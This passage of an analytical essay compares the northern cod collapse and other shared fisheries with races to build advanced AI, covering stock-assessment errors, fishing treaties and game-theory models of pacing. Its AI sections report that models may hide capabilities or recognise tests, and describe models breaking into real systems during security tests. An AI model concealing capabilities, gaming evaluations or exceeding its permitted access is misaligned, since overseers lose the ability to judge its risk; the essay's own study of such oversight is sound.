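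The fishers' association asked three biologists at Memorial University to check the government's figures. They concluded in 1986 that boats had caught between 30 and 50 percent of the harvestable stock each year since 1977. The department dismissed their report as superficial and biased.

Yet Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich point out in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* that the department's own scientific committee reached much the same conclusion at a meeting that November. The committee found that the catches it had recommended since 1977 should have been 30 to 70 percent lower to achieve the intended rate of fishing. In a paper for the same meeting, George Winters, a senior scientist in the department, blamed too much reliance on trawler catch rates. He also found that inshore catches were lower when trawlers took a larger share of the stock, so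 cold water was not the only possible explanation for the fishers' empty nets.

The department might have acted on these findings if its research survey that autumn had not produced an extraordinarily high estimate of the stock. According to Hutchings and colleagues, the cod could not possibly have multiplied so much in a year. The department nevertheless used the estimate in the 1987 assessment, where it seemed to confirm the high trawler catch rates. Harris's panel later traced the estimate to a probable change in the timing of the survey.

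### From the 1989 revision to the closure

In January 1989 the scientists cut their estimate of the stock by about a third and recommended lowering that year's quota from 266,000 tonnes to 125,000. The fisheries minister, Tom Siddon, set it at 235,000 and appointed a panel under Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University, to find out what had gone wrong.

The panel reported in February 1990. It measured fishing pressure by the fishing mortality rate, F. If nothing else kills the fish, fishing at rate F removes a share 1 − e^(−F) of the harvestable fish in a year. At the target rate of 0.20, that is 18 percent. The panel put the actual rate at 0.45 or higher, which means at least 36 percent, and urged the government to cut the rate to 0.30 immediately and to 0.20 as soon as possible.

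Foreign boats cannot explain a gap that wide. If they took a fifth of the catch, removing them would have lowered the rate from 0.45 to about 0.36, still nearly double the target. The minister's 1989 quota exceeded the scientists' advice by 110,000 tonnes, more than the foreign fleets reported catching in any year in the table.

Even the panel, which had outside experts, full access to the department's data and a mandate to look for errors, seems to have missed much of the decline. Harris found the trend in the stock fairly steady since 1984 and saw no sign that anything "drastic or threatening" had happened, but warned that catches could not continue at that level. *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science* cites later estimates that the stock fell from 1,140,000 tonnes in 1985 to 488,000 in late 1989.

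For 1991 the scientists offered three possible catch limits: 100,000 tonnes (which matched the long-term target), 150,000 and 170,000. They also advised that there was no need to reach the target that year, so the committee of officials and industry representatives that advised the minister discussed 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000 and never considered 100,000. The papers contained little about how likely the stock was to grow or shrink under each option. The minister chose 190,000, more than any of the scientists' three figures.

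Canada closed the fishery on 2 July 1992 and expected to reopen it in two years. A graph in the government's press release showed the spawning stock growing more than sixfold by 1994. Hutchings and colleagues compare this with published estimates that a small cod population grows by between 9 and 19 percent a year. At those rates, a sixfold increase takes roughly ten to twenty years, so the department was still overestimating how fast the cod could recover when it closed the fishery.

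### Why trawlers kept finding fish

Nobody can count the cod in an area this large, so scientists work backwards from the catch. If boats land 150,000 tonnes and that is 25 percent of the stock, the stock must be 600,000 tonnes. If it is 15 percent, the stock must be a million tonnes. Harris uses this example to show how much the estimate depends on the percentage. The department estimated that percentage from how much trawlers caught for a given amount of fishing and how much its research ship caught in yearly surveys.

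Trawler catch rates were misleading partly because the crews were improving. Canadian companies expanded into these waters after 1977, and over the next few years their crews learned the grounds and bought better equipment. They caught more in the same time, and scientists read this as a sign of more cod. To test how much this mattered, Harris's panel recalculated fishing mortality for 1988 while leaving out more and more of the early years. The estimate was 0.34 using trawler records from 1978 onwards, then rose as high as 0.57 before settling at 0.45.

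The behaviour of the fish made the problem worse. Cod form dense shoals, which trawler crews look for, and a crew that finds one can still fill its net when the stock has shrunk. Catch rates therefore stay high while the stock falls, an effect called hyperstability.

Suppose the catch rate is proportional to the size of the stock raised to the power 0.3. If the stock falls by 80 percent, the catch rate falls to 0.2^0.3, or 62 percent of its old level. Managers who assume that the catch rate is proportional to the stock itself will think they have lost 38 percent of the fish. If the boats have meanwhile become 50 percent more efficient, the managers will see almost no change in the catch rate.

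| Stock remaining | Catch rate, same boats | Catch rate, boats 50% more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 150% |
| 50% | 81% | 122% |
| 20% | 62% | 93% |
| 5% | 41% | 61% |

The power of 0.3 is only an illustration, but the survey records contain a similar pattern. Hutchings (1996), in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, sorted the research ship's tows by how much cod they brought up. Between 1981 and 1992, tows with less than 100 kilograms rose from 76 to 97 percent of the total, while tows with 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22 to 2 percent. The share with more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 percent until 1992 and then dropped to zero. Hutchings suggests that a few dense shoals persisted because cod kept joining them from the sparser areas nearby. A trawler crew that could find the shoals would have noticed little decline until the surrounding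 fish ran out.

The research ship trawled at randomly chosen places instead of seeking out shoals, so its catches should have followed the stock more closely than the trawlers' did. The survey index had fallen since 1983 while trawler catch rates rose. Winters complained that the scientists had assumed the truth lay somewhere between the two, without asking whether one or both were wrong. Catches from random tows also vary a lot from year to year, which made it easier to discount a bad result and, in 1986, to accept a good one.

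Managers then set the wrong quota because their estimate of the stock was wrong. If they believe there are 1 million tonnes of cod and allow boats to take 20 percent, the quota is 200,000 tonnes. If there are really only 500,000 tonnes, the boats take 40 percent of the stock.

In the earlier worked example, taking slightly too large a share each year did almost no harm, but taking 40 percent is ruinous because the model stock never grows that fast. If managers keep believing there are twice as many fish as there are, the stock shrinks from 500 thousand tonnes to 154 thousand in ten years and never stabilises. If they keep the quota at 200 thousand tonnes, the cod run out in the fifth year.

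### Overfishing or cold water

Both sides in the scientific dispute accept that people caught too many cod, but they disagree about whether fishing was enough to cause the collapse. Hutchings reviewed the proposed explanations and identified excessive fishing as "the sole significant cause". He and the biologist Ransom Myers had argued in 1994 that the cod seemed to move south only because trawlers wiped them out in the north first.

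If the environment had caused the collapse, fewer young cod would probably have survived in the years before it. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, looked for such a fall in six Canadian cod stocks and found none. They calculated that their test would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20 percent, so finding none is evidence against an environmental cause.

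They did find that estimates scientists had reconstructed from commercial catches showed fewer and fewer young fish from the early 1980s, while the surveys did not. One explanation is that crews were throwing small cod overboard, which kills the fish without adding to the recorded catch. In all six stocks, more young cod died when more adults did, as one would expect if heavier fishing meant more discarding. This result is less decisive than the first, because a harsh environment might also kill young and old fish together.

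Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1996), in *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, compared 20 cod stocks and found very heavy fishing in the years before each stock reached its lowest point. As the stocks collapsed, boats caught a growing share of the fish that were left. Quotas that lag behind a shrinking stock would have this effect, especially when the remaining fish are easy to find.

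Rose and colleagues argue that the cod moved south. Temperatures off Newfoundland were near record lows in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Capelin, the cod's main food, declined sharply off Labrador in 1989 and moved away. In the early 1990s about 450,000 tonnes of cod appeared in the south, at four times the density of the 1980s, while numbers fell in the north.

Their most unusual evidence comes from blood samples. Cod produce a natural antifreeze, and those from colder waters seem able to produce more of it. Researchers had kept cod from the same southern area in tanks nearly every winter since 1980. From 1991, the fish they collected there produced over 60 percent more antifreeze than earlier fish had, although the winters were no colder. The typical weight of a southern cod of a given age also fell by about a quarter in 1991 and 1992, to near that of northern fish. Both changes are hard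 to explain if the northern cod simply died where they were.

This account may also involve higher natural mortality, meaning deaths from causes other than fishing. The government's 1992 forecast assumed a constant natural mortality rate of 0.2. If cold or hunger killed more cod than usual around 1990, boats caught fewer of the missing fish than the scientists supposed. The department now holds that climate and capelin affect the stock, which is closer to Rose's view than to Hutchings's.

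There is good evidence both that the cod moved south and that fishing was far too heavy. Rose and colleagues think the two are connected, because the move crowded the cod into places where Canadian and foreign boats could catch them easily. They also have little doubt that the cod would not have declined this much without fishing. The cold is therefore a weak excuse for the managers, since a quota based on the true size of the stock would have left more fish to survive a few bad years.

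### What officials let scientists say

Some critics blame the department's control of its scientists as well as the scientists' methods. According to Hutchings and colleagues, scientists could object at assessment meetings, but the final document gave only the consensus as the official position, often with no indication of how uncertain it was. The department also withheld survey data from some of its own scientists and told staff not to discuss politically sensitive matters in public.

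The clearest examples come from 1995, three years after the closure. A government scientist told a newspaper that the collapse was "simply overfishing" and received a written reprimand, although published research supported the statement. The same year, a draft report on cod in the Gulf of St Lawrence said that seals and the environment were unlikely to have killed so many fish. A senior official in Ottawa asked whether there was evidence for this. The regional office deleted the sentence, even though scientists had advised that the evidence supported it.

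The department had its own explanation in each case. In its letter to the scientist, it said the comments lacked balance and disregarded colleagues' opinions. A former head of the scientific committee said the 1986 report by the university biologists was easy to discount because its analysis was "somewhat naive". A retired senior official defended separating scientific advice from decisions by saying that policy was the minister's job. That is reasonable, but it does not explain why ministers received so little information about the risks of each option.

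These examples are good evidence of control after the collapse, but weaker evidence that control caused it. In 1986 the department's committee recorded that it had overestimated the stock, so nobody was hiding the problem from the scientists, but they failed to act on the finding. Harris suspected a strong emotional and intellectual commitment to the idea that the fishing policy was working, which may explain the failure better than censorship does.

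*The Role of Weak Fisheries Science* goes further and accuses politicians of using weak science to justify overfishing. It also claims that appointing Harris helped them avoid the blame. Scientific error cannot excuse the 1989 decision, at least, because the scientists had corrected their estimate by then and the minister still set a quota nearly twice what they advised.

### How a single AI project could misjudge the danger

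Rivals might stop racing to build advanced AI if one developer got far ahead, or if they merged into a single project. The cod collapse suggests that ending the race would not be enough to make AI development safe. A project with no rivals could still wrongly believe it was far from losing control of its systems.

A merger would remove one source of danger. Suppose each developer estimates how capable AI can become before people lose control, and stops when it reaches that level. If each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, a single project has a 50 percent chance of going too far. With ten developers making independent errors, the chance that at least one goes too far is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9 percent. The difference is smaller if all ten rely on the same tests, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. And if the tests make AI look safer than it is, as trawler catch rates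 made the fish stock look larger than it was, even a single project will probably go too far.

AI companies already make judgements of this kind. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its own models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that conclusion for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that current methods would detect a higher risk.

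A reassuring result is weak evidence of low risk if it would probably appear even when the risk is high. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high, and a test always finds low risk when the risk is low but also does so 80 percent of the time when the risk is high. A finding of low risk then lowers the chance that the risk is high only from 10 percent to about 8 percent. Trawler catch rates in the 1980s were this kind of test, because a good catch was likely whether or not the stock was healthy.

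Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges part of the problem. Among other limitations, it lists that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, that they may recognise tests more often, and that their relevant capabilities might change suddenly as they get larger.

The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capability was limited, but companies are working to increase that capability, and it is becoming hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The tests still helped METR judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but METR needed more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

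A developer may pass its own warning line without noticing. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI progress beyond what people can supervise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Fisheries managers lose their warning in the same way when they cannot tell whether a stock has fallen below its limit reference point.

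Outside reviewers can help, as the university biologists could have in 1986. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It discovered a fourth, which that search had missed, only while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR. It then searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, and published the results.

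Reviewers still depend on what a developer lets them see and say. The October review of misalignment risk relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. It put tighter limits on the evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster.

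Competition therefore gives developers a reason for secrecy as well as haste. A merged project would have fewer commercial secrets to protect and might let outsiders see more, but that isn't guaranteed. The Canadian department had no competitor in fisheries science, yet it withheld data and disciplined a scientist for disagreeing in public.

### Competition inside the zone

The best answer to this view is that the race continued after 1977, now among Canadians. The government controlled the total catch, but boat owners, processing companies and provinces all wanted more of it. Harris describes a rush to invest in boats and fish plants after Canada took over the fishery. Trawlers from Nova Scotia moved into northern waters where they had not fished before. Inshore fishers accused the trawler fleet of taking their fish and destroying the spawning grounds, while trawler crews accused inshore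 fishers of killing cod too young to breed.

The division of powers between governments made it harder to stop this growth. The federal government managed the catch, but the provinces licensed the plants that processed it. A province could approve another plant and gain the jobs, then press Ottawa for the fish to keep it open. About 35,000 people worked in fishing or processing in the Newfoundland and Labrador communities next to the northern cod, and unemployment in the province was above 16 percent. A minister who halved the quota in 1989 would have put many of them out of work to prevent a collapse that might not have happened.

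This competition also helped cause the scientific mistakes in Canada, which the view treats as an alternative explanation to racing. Boat owners bought better equipment to catch more fish than their neighbours, and the higher catch rates misled the scientists. Plant owners needed a steady supply of cod, and Harris observes that excess processing capacity puts pressure on a government to adopt the most optimistic estimate.

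Some evidence suggests that racing was secondary. During the 1980s the government gave each large trawler company its own share of the quota, so a company no longer had to catch the fish before its rivals did. Harris thinks this may be why trawlers became less efficient in the later years. Dividing the quota did not save the cod, because the total quota was far too high. A better estimate of the stock might have saved them, at least before 1989, when officials still thought their policy was cautious.

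Misjudgement is the better explanation for the overfishing of the early 1980s, but it doesn't explain the delay after January 1989 as well as competing demands for jobs and fish do. By then the scientists had told the minister that the quota should fall by more than half, and it fell by 12 percent. Foreign boats made the effects of both mistakes worse but caused neither.

A merged AI project could have the same trouble. Its members would no longer need to beat one another to a more capable model, but each might still press for more computing power, an earlier release or a larger share of the profits. Investors would have paid for data centres that earn nothing while idle. If the project's scientists then reported that they had underestimated the danger, its leaders could stop without losing to a rival, as Canada could have in 1989, but they would still have to tell their own members that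 they were stopping.

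## The view that rivals can stop in time when the conditions are right

Fishing states have sometimes agreed to stop, even when they distrusted one another. On this view, neither racing nor restraint is inevitable, and whether rivals hold back depends on the conditions. States shared each of the three stocks below, with very different results, and two economic models help explain why.

### Pollock in the Donut Hole

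The Donut Hole is an area of international water in the middle of the Bering Sea, surrounded by the American and Russian fishing zones. Boats from any country could fish there for pollock, a relative of cod. The yearly catch rose eightfold between 1984 and 1989 and then almost vanished, according to the *Report of the 28th Annual Conference of the Parties* (2024) from NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency. The stock estimates beside the catch figures come from the agency's older tables.

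| Year | Catch in the Donut Hole (thousand tonnes) | Estimated stock in the surrounding basin (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 181 | no estimate |
| 1986 | 1,040 | no estimate |
| 1988 | 1,396 | 3,993 |
| 1989 | 1,448 | 3,473 |
| 1990 | 917 | no estimate |
| 1991 | 293 | 2,138 |
| 1992 | 10 | 1,480 |

The estimates are rough because research ships survey the pollock that spawn near Bogoslof Island, in American waters, and scientists assume that these fish make up 60 percent of the stock. If the assumption is right, boats in the Donut Hole took 42 percent of the stock in 1989. Boats near Bogoslof Island also caught these pollock, taking 316,000 tonnes in 1991, more than all the fleets in the Donut Hole took that year.

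In 1992 China, Japan, Poland, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed to stop fishing for pollock in the international waters of the central Bering Sea. The annual catch had already fallen by more than 99 percent, from over 1.4 million tonnes in 1989 to about 10,000, so they gave up far less than they would have by stopping in 1989.

Under the treaty that followed, the *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Pollock Resources* (1994), the six states set the catch limit by consensus. If they cannot agree, the limit is automatically zero unless the stock reaches 1.67 million tonnes. A state that wants to fish therefore can't reopen the fishery by refusing to cooperate. For northern cod before 1973, by contrast, there was no catch limit if states did not agree on one.

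The treaty also lets its members monitor one another. They must share their boats' satellite positions in real time, and the boats must carry observers, according to the text in a Marine Mammal Commission compendium. As of 2023, the US Coast Guard knew of no boats breaking the ban.

The stock has not recovered. One estimate, 1.7 million tonnes for 1995, was slightly above the level for reopening the fishery, but the estimate for 1996 was 970,000 tonnes. A later NOAA Fisheries document records that after more than 12 years without fishing, scientists could not identify a single cause for the lack of recovery. The latest survey, from 2020, suggests a stock of about 575,000 tonnes, a third of what the treaty requires, and the catch limit for 2024 was still zero. The six states have kept their agreement for three decades, but they made it too late to save the fishery.

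### The central Arctic Ocean

In October 2018 ten parties, including the United States, Russia, China and the European Union, signed the Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean. Sea ice had long kept fishing boats out of these waters, but it was melting, and nobody knew whether there were enough fish to support a fishery.

The parties agreed not to allow commercial fishing for 16 years after the agreement took effect in 2021, and to study the ecosystem together in the meantime. The ban then continues for five years at a time unless one of them objects.

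These rivals held back without knowing the collapse point, and their ignorance was a reason to wait. Players in the one-shot threshold game also don't know the threshold and usually give too little, but for them restraint requires an immediate sacrifice. The Arctic parties gave up only the chance of a future fishery. The ban will face a harder test if their scientists find a valuable stock, because a single objection could then end it in 2037.

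### Mackerel in the northeast Atlantic

Mackerel swim through the waters of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland, and Russian boats catch them in international waters. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises these governments on a safe total catch, but they set their own quotas, which add up to more than ICES advises. Since 2010 catches have exceeded the advised amount by an average of 39 percent, according to World Fishing's *ICES recommends huge quota cuts to Northeast Atlantic mackerel, blue whiting*.

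For 2026, ICES (2025) advised a mackerel catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes, 70 percent less than it had advised for 2025. The spawning stock had fallen below its limit reference point, and the governments had not agreed on a long-term plan for managing it. The European Union asked the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, to follow the advice. Most members refused, as WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic* reports.

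Three of these governments, Norway, the Faroe Islands and the United Kingdom, agreed on quotas in 2024, according to IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024). But the other governments could still catch the fish these three spared. Russia set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes for 2026, which The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) gives as 22.5 percent of the total catch limit. That implies a total limit of about 300,000 tonnes, 72 percent above the advice. In August 2026 the commission capped Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes, and barred other members from refuelling boats that carried more.

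ICES more than doubled its advised catch for 2027, to just under 352,000 tonnes, because the spawning stock was back above the precautionary limit, as Jonassen (2026) reports in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes the same advice as an 11 percent cut because it compares the advice with the actual catch, not with the previous advice. An 11 percent cut would mean boats were catching about 395,000 tonnes in 2026, more than twice what ICES had advised.

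The mackerel stock was doing slightly better than expected but was still overfished, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11%* (2026). Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute says in *Mackerel Scomber scombrus* that the 2026 advice had depended heavily on assumptions about young fish. A government that followed that advice would have cut its catch deeply to stay within a limit that doubled a year later, while its rivals went on fishing. Governments may now find it easier to ignore the next warning, even if it is accurate.

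### Why some agreements held

Agreement is possible even when a stock is valuable and the parties are hostile. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas* that the two countries agreed in October 2026 to raise these quotas in the Barents Sea, despite conflicts over access to fishing grounds and ports. The two countries set a common limit, although raising it isn't restraint. They have also long divided the cod equally after setting some aside for other countries.

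| Stock | Parties | What they were catching | Shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut Hole pollock | 6 | Almost nothing by 1992 | None needed | Closed since the early 1990s |
| Central Arctic fish | 10 | Nothing | None needed | Ban until at least 2037 |
| Northeast Atlantic mackerel | 7 | Hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year | Disputed | Catches well above advice |
| Barents Sea cod | 2 | A large yearly catch | Settled | A common limit each year |

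Existing profits seem to matter most. Governments agreed to stop fishing where they had no catch to give up, either because fishing had not begun or because it had ruined the stock. Where they had an industry to protect, they agreed on a common limit only if they had also agreed on how to share the catch. When ICES says that the mackerel catch must fall, every government can accept this and still argue that the others should make the cut.

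The number of parties cannot explain the results by itself, because the Arctic agreement has the most. It may matter more when there is money to divide, since two countries can agree on shares more easily than seven. Being able to observe one another is not enough either. The mackerel governments announce their quotas publicly, and everyone can see that the total is too high. Observation helps only if the others will respond to a breach, as the commission did with Russia in 2026. (Four cases are too few to separate these causes with any confidence.)

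Research on smaller fisheries supports much of this. Elinor Ostrom and colleagues based their conclusions about monitoring and graded penalties on hundreds of attempts by users to manage a shared resource themselves. Dasdan also lists small groups and clear boundaries among the conditions that help such arrangements last. Paniagua and Rayamajhee (2024), in *Governing the global fisheries commons*, add ways of settling disputes and keeping outsiders away. For example, divers who catch sea urchins off southern California worked out their own limits after the urchin population had fallen by 75 percent. Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* describes this case, but notes that Ostrom developed many of these ideas in small, close communities and that rules are hard to enforce on the open ocean. The leading AI developers are a small group and know who their rivals are, but they are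 much further from having agreed penalties.

### Staying at a level already proved safe

In *Threatening thresholds?* (2017), the economist Florian Diekert uses a model to show how rivals might hold back without knowing where the danger begins. Several users share a resource that grows back completely each year unless their total use exceeds a fixed threshold, in which case it collapses for good. They don't know the threshold, but they know that their past level of use has not caused a collapse. Using more will either show that a higher level is also safe or destroy the resource.

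Suppose two users share a resource of 100 units a year. They know that using 80 in total is safe, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 100. Each takes 40. They value a unit next year half as much as a unit now, so all future years together count as much as the present one.

If one of the two users takes an extra unit, there is a 1 in 20 chance of losing a future worth 40, an expected loss of 2. The user gains the extra unit this year and, if nothing goes wrong, half a unit in every later year, because the two will share the higher safe level. That gain comes to about 1.5, so even a selfish user is better off not taking the extra unit.

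Now suppose the proven level is only 40, so each user takes 20, and the threshold could be anywhere from 40 to 100. An extra unit has a 1 in 60 chance of destroying a future worth 20, so the expected loss is a third of a unit, while the gain is still about 1.5. Each further unit is worth taking too, so the users empty the resource in the first year.

| Safe level at the start | What the two users do |
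|---|---|
| 75 or more | Stay there for good |
| Between 50 and 75 | Increase their use once, then stay at the new level if the resource survives |
| 50 or less | Take everything at once |

The rivals never increase their use twice, because a successful step leaves them with more to lose and narrows the range where the threshold could be. But that one step can be reckless. From a safe level of 60, two rivals go up to 90, with a 75 percent chance of collapse, whereas a single owner would go only to 70, with a 25 percent chance. Patience makes the rivals much more cautious. If they value next year's unit at 90 percent of this year's, they stay put at any safe level of 55 or more.

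Even at 80, each user holds back only if the other does. A user who expects the other to take everything expects to lose the resource anyway, and may as well take as much as possible first. So a valuable safe level makes restraint possible, but rivals still need some reason to trust each other.

Applied to AI, the model suggests that developers could stop at their present capabilities if those were profitable enough and they believed the next step might be fatal. But the model assumes that collapse follows immediately when resource users cross the threshold, so a past without disaster proves that the present level is safe, and AI developers have no such proof.

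### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the model with two AI firms and a rising safety threshold, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh do not assume that crossing the threshold causes an immediate collapse. Each firm chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), while the threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The hazard is the chance of disaster per unit of time above the threshold. Both firms face it even if only one is above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

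A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α when it races, and shrinks with its rival's capability, at a rate β when the rival races. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, meaning they develop exactly as fast as the safety threshold rises, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk.

To see how this works, suppose that racing raises a firm's own profit by 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 percent. Safety advances at half of full speed, the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year, and the hazard is the same however far they are above the threshold. Starting at the threshold, with this year's profit equal to 1, the total future profit each firm can expect is:

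racing: 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + hazard)

pacing: 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5

| Hazard per year | Expected profit if both race | Expected profit if both pace | What firms may settle on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 5 | Only pacing |

When the hazard is below 0.1, each firm earns more by racing, even though racing may destroy them both. The general formula for this lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together.

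Above a hazard of 0.2, a leader does better by pacing even if its rival keeps racing, because the risk it avoids by briefly slowing down outweighs the ground it loses. This upper limit, (1 − g)α, is higher than the first limit because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth without slowing its rival's.

Between 0.1 and 0.2, the result depends on what the firms expect of each other. Both would rather pace, but a firm that slows down while its rival races forever loses its lead and gains nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that does this earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing. A credible promise by both firms could therefore change the outcome without changing the technology or anyone's motives.

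Faster safety research also helps, because firms would give up less growth by staying safe. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50 percent, pacing would become possible at a hazard of 0.04, and racing would stop making sense above 0.08.

This is only partly reassuring. At a hazard of 0.05 a year, two racing firms have a 50 percent chance of disaster within 14 years, and the model predicts that they will race anyway because they lose only their profits in a disaster. If their executives also care about staying alive, or about other people, pacing becomes easier to sustain. Firms that are already far above the safety threshold may keep racing even if they would have paced from a safer start, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and leave them exposed to the hazard in the meantime.

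### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

AI developers usually have more capable systems internally than the ones they have released. The model represents this as a delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm can then pretend to pace while it races in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheating firm has a lead that it will keep.

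With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is less than about three years. At 0.11, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the longest workable delay is about six months. The delay doesn't matter if the hazard is so high that a firm wouldn't want to race even unobserved, or so low that firms race regardless of what they can observe.

The delay therefore matters in the middle range, where an agreement would do the most good. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal research. The satellite trackers and observers under the Donut Hole treaty serve a similar purpose, but a fishing boat is easier to follow than a research project. AI companies also have commercial reasons to limit what evaluators may publish, as Anthropic did in October 2026.

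The model assumes that both firms always know where the safety threshold is, though its title might lead readers to overlook this. The threshold moves, but the firms can see it move, so they know how fast they may go and whether a rival has gone too far. If they had to guess, an honest firm with an optimistic estimate could appear to be cheating, and its rival might start racing in response. Firms could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing to limit something they can measure, such as the computing power used to train an AI system. They would then have to hope that the agreed limit was below the real threshold, as fishing states do with a quota.

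### Calls for pacing and a moratorium

The 2026 calls for pacing came from inside the AI industry. The July letter, which came two months before Amodei's call, had more than 1,300 signatures from people who worked at leading AI companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among the rival executives who then backed Amodei.

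If the companies are in the middle range of the model, such statements could be useful, because each company needs a reason to expect that the others will slow down too. But an executive who wants to race also has a reason to call for pacing, since rivals might listen and slow down. The paper mentions critics who suspect another motive because they think government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms. A company's willingness to let others check its internal work would be better evidence of its intentions than its support for pacing.

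Governments may also have a selfish reason to stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or declare a moratorium. They assume that if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI, which would be a catastrophe for both states. A state that races against a paused rival has a better chance of winning.

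The result depends on how bad loss of control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. Suppose the two states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. With the paper's main settings, its formulas give these results:

| How bad loss of control is (benefit of winning = 1) | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
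| More than 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect |

On these figures, any government that regards loss of control as the end of its country should at least be willing to pause together with its rival. A joint pause is harder to reach when one state is far ahead. The leader is willing to pause because it will probably win anyway, but a state far behind will join only if the catastrophe is at least about 4.2 times as bad as winning is good.

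If a government puts the risk from racing at 1 percent instead of 15, with the same advantage in speed, the lower limit rises from 1.6 to about 38. So two governments could agree on how bad extinction would be and still disagree about a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, and cite public letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are signs of worry, but they don't show that any government puts the risk as high as 15 percent. The model also treats the race as a single choice by two states, and leaves out how each would check that the other had stopped.

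### When there is already a lot at stake

Sceptics can say that these cases mostly show states agreeing to stop when they had little to give up. The Arctic had no fishing industry, and by 1992 the Donut Hole had almost no fish. Restraint failed in the mackerel fishery, which was profitable. AI companies have customers, investors and expensive data centres, and their governments expect military and economic advantages, so AI looks more like the mackerel fishery than the Arctic. Dasdan reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with past arms control agreements on eight dimensions. He judges the conditions for AI to be less favourable on most of them than they were for the agreements that succeeded.

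Supporters of this view can reply that existing profits don't always discourage restraint. MSC's *Mackerel supplies under threat* reports that ICES asked governments to cut their existing mackerel catch by 77 percent for 2026. Pacing, by contrast, would let AI companies keep selling their current systems and improving them, but more slowly. They would give up part of their future growth, which is closer to what the Arctic parties did. In Diekert's model, users with a valuable safe level have more reason to stay there because they have more to lose.

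This reply is partly right, but companies may not see their present systems as enough to sustain them. Many have borrowed or raised money on the promise of much more capable ones, and investors who expected rapid growth will count slower growth as a loss. An agreement would be easier to reach about a capability that nobody has built yet, such as AI systems that carry out AI research without human help, than about products already on sale. But companies are getting closer to that capability, and the more they spend on it, the less it will resemble an Arctic sea where nobody has started fishing.

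## The view that AI development is a contest for a prize, not a shared stock

Fishers overfish because they share a stock that shrinks as they use it. AI developers share no such stock, so critics of the comparison think it misdescribes why developers race. Because each developer wants a lead over the others, a rule that would save a fishery might do little to slow them. On this view, fishing and AI development differ in what triggers the disaster, who suffers beforehand, what the competitors want, and what a pause achieves.

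### The total catch and the most capable system

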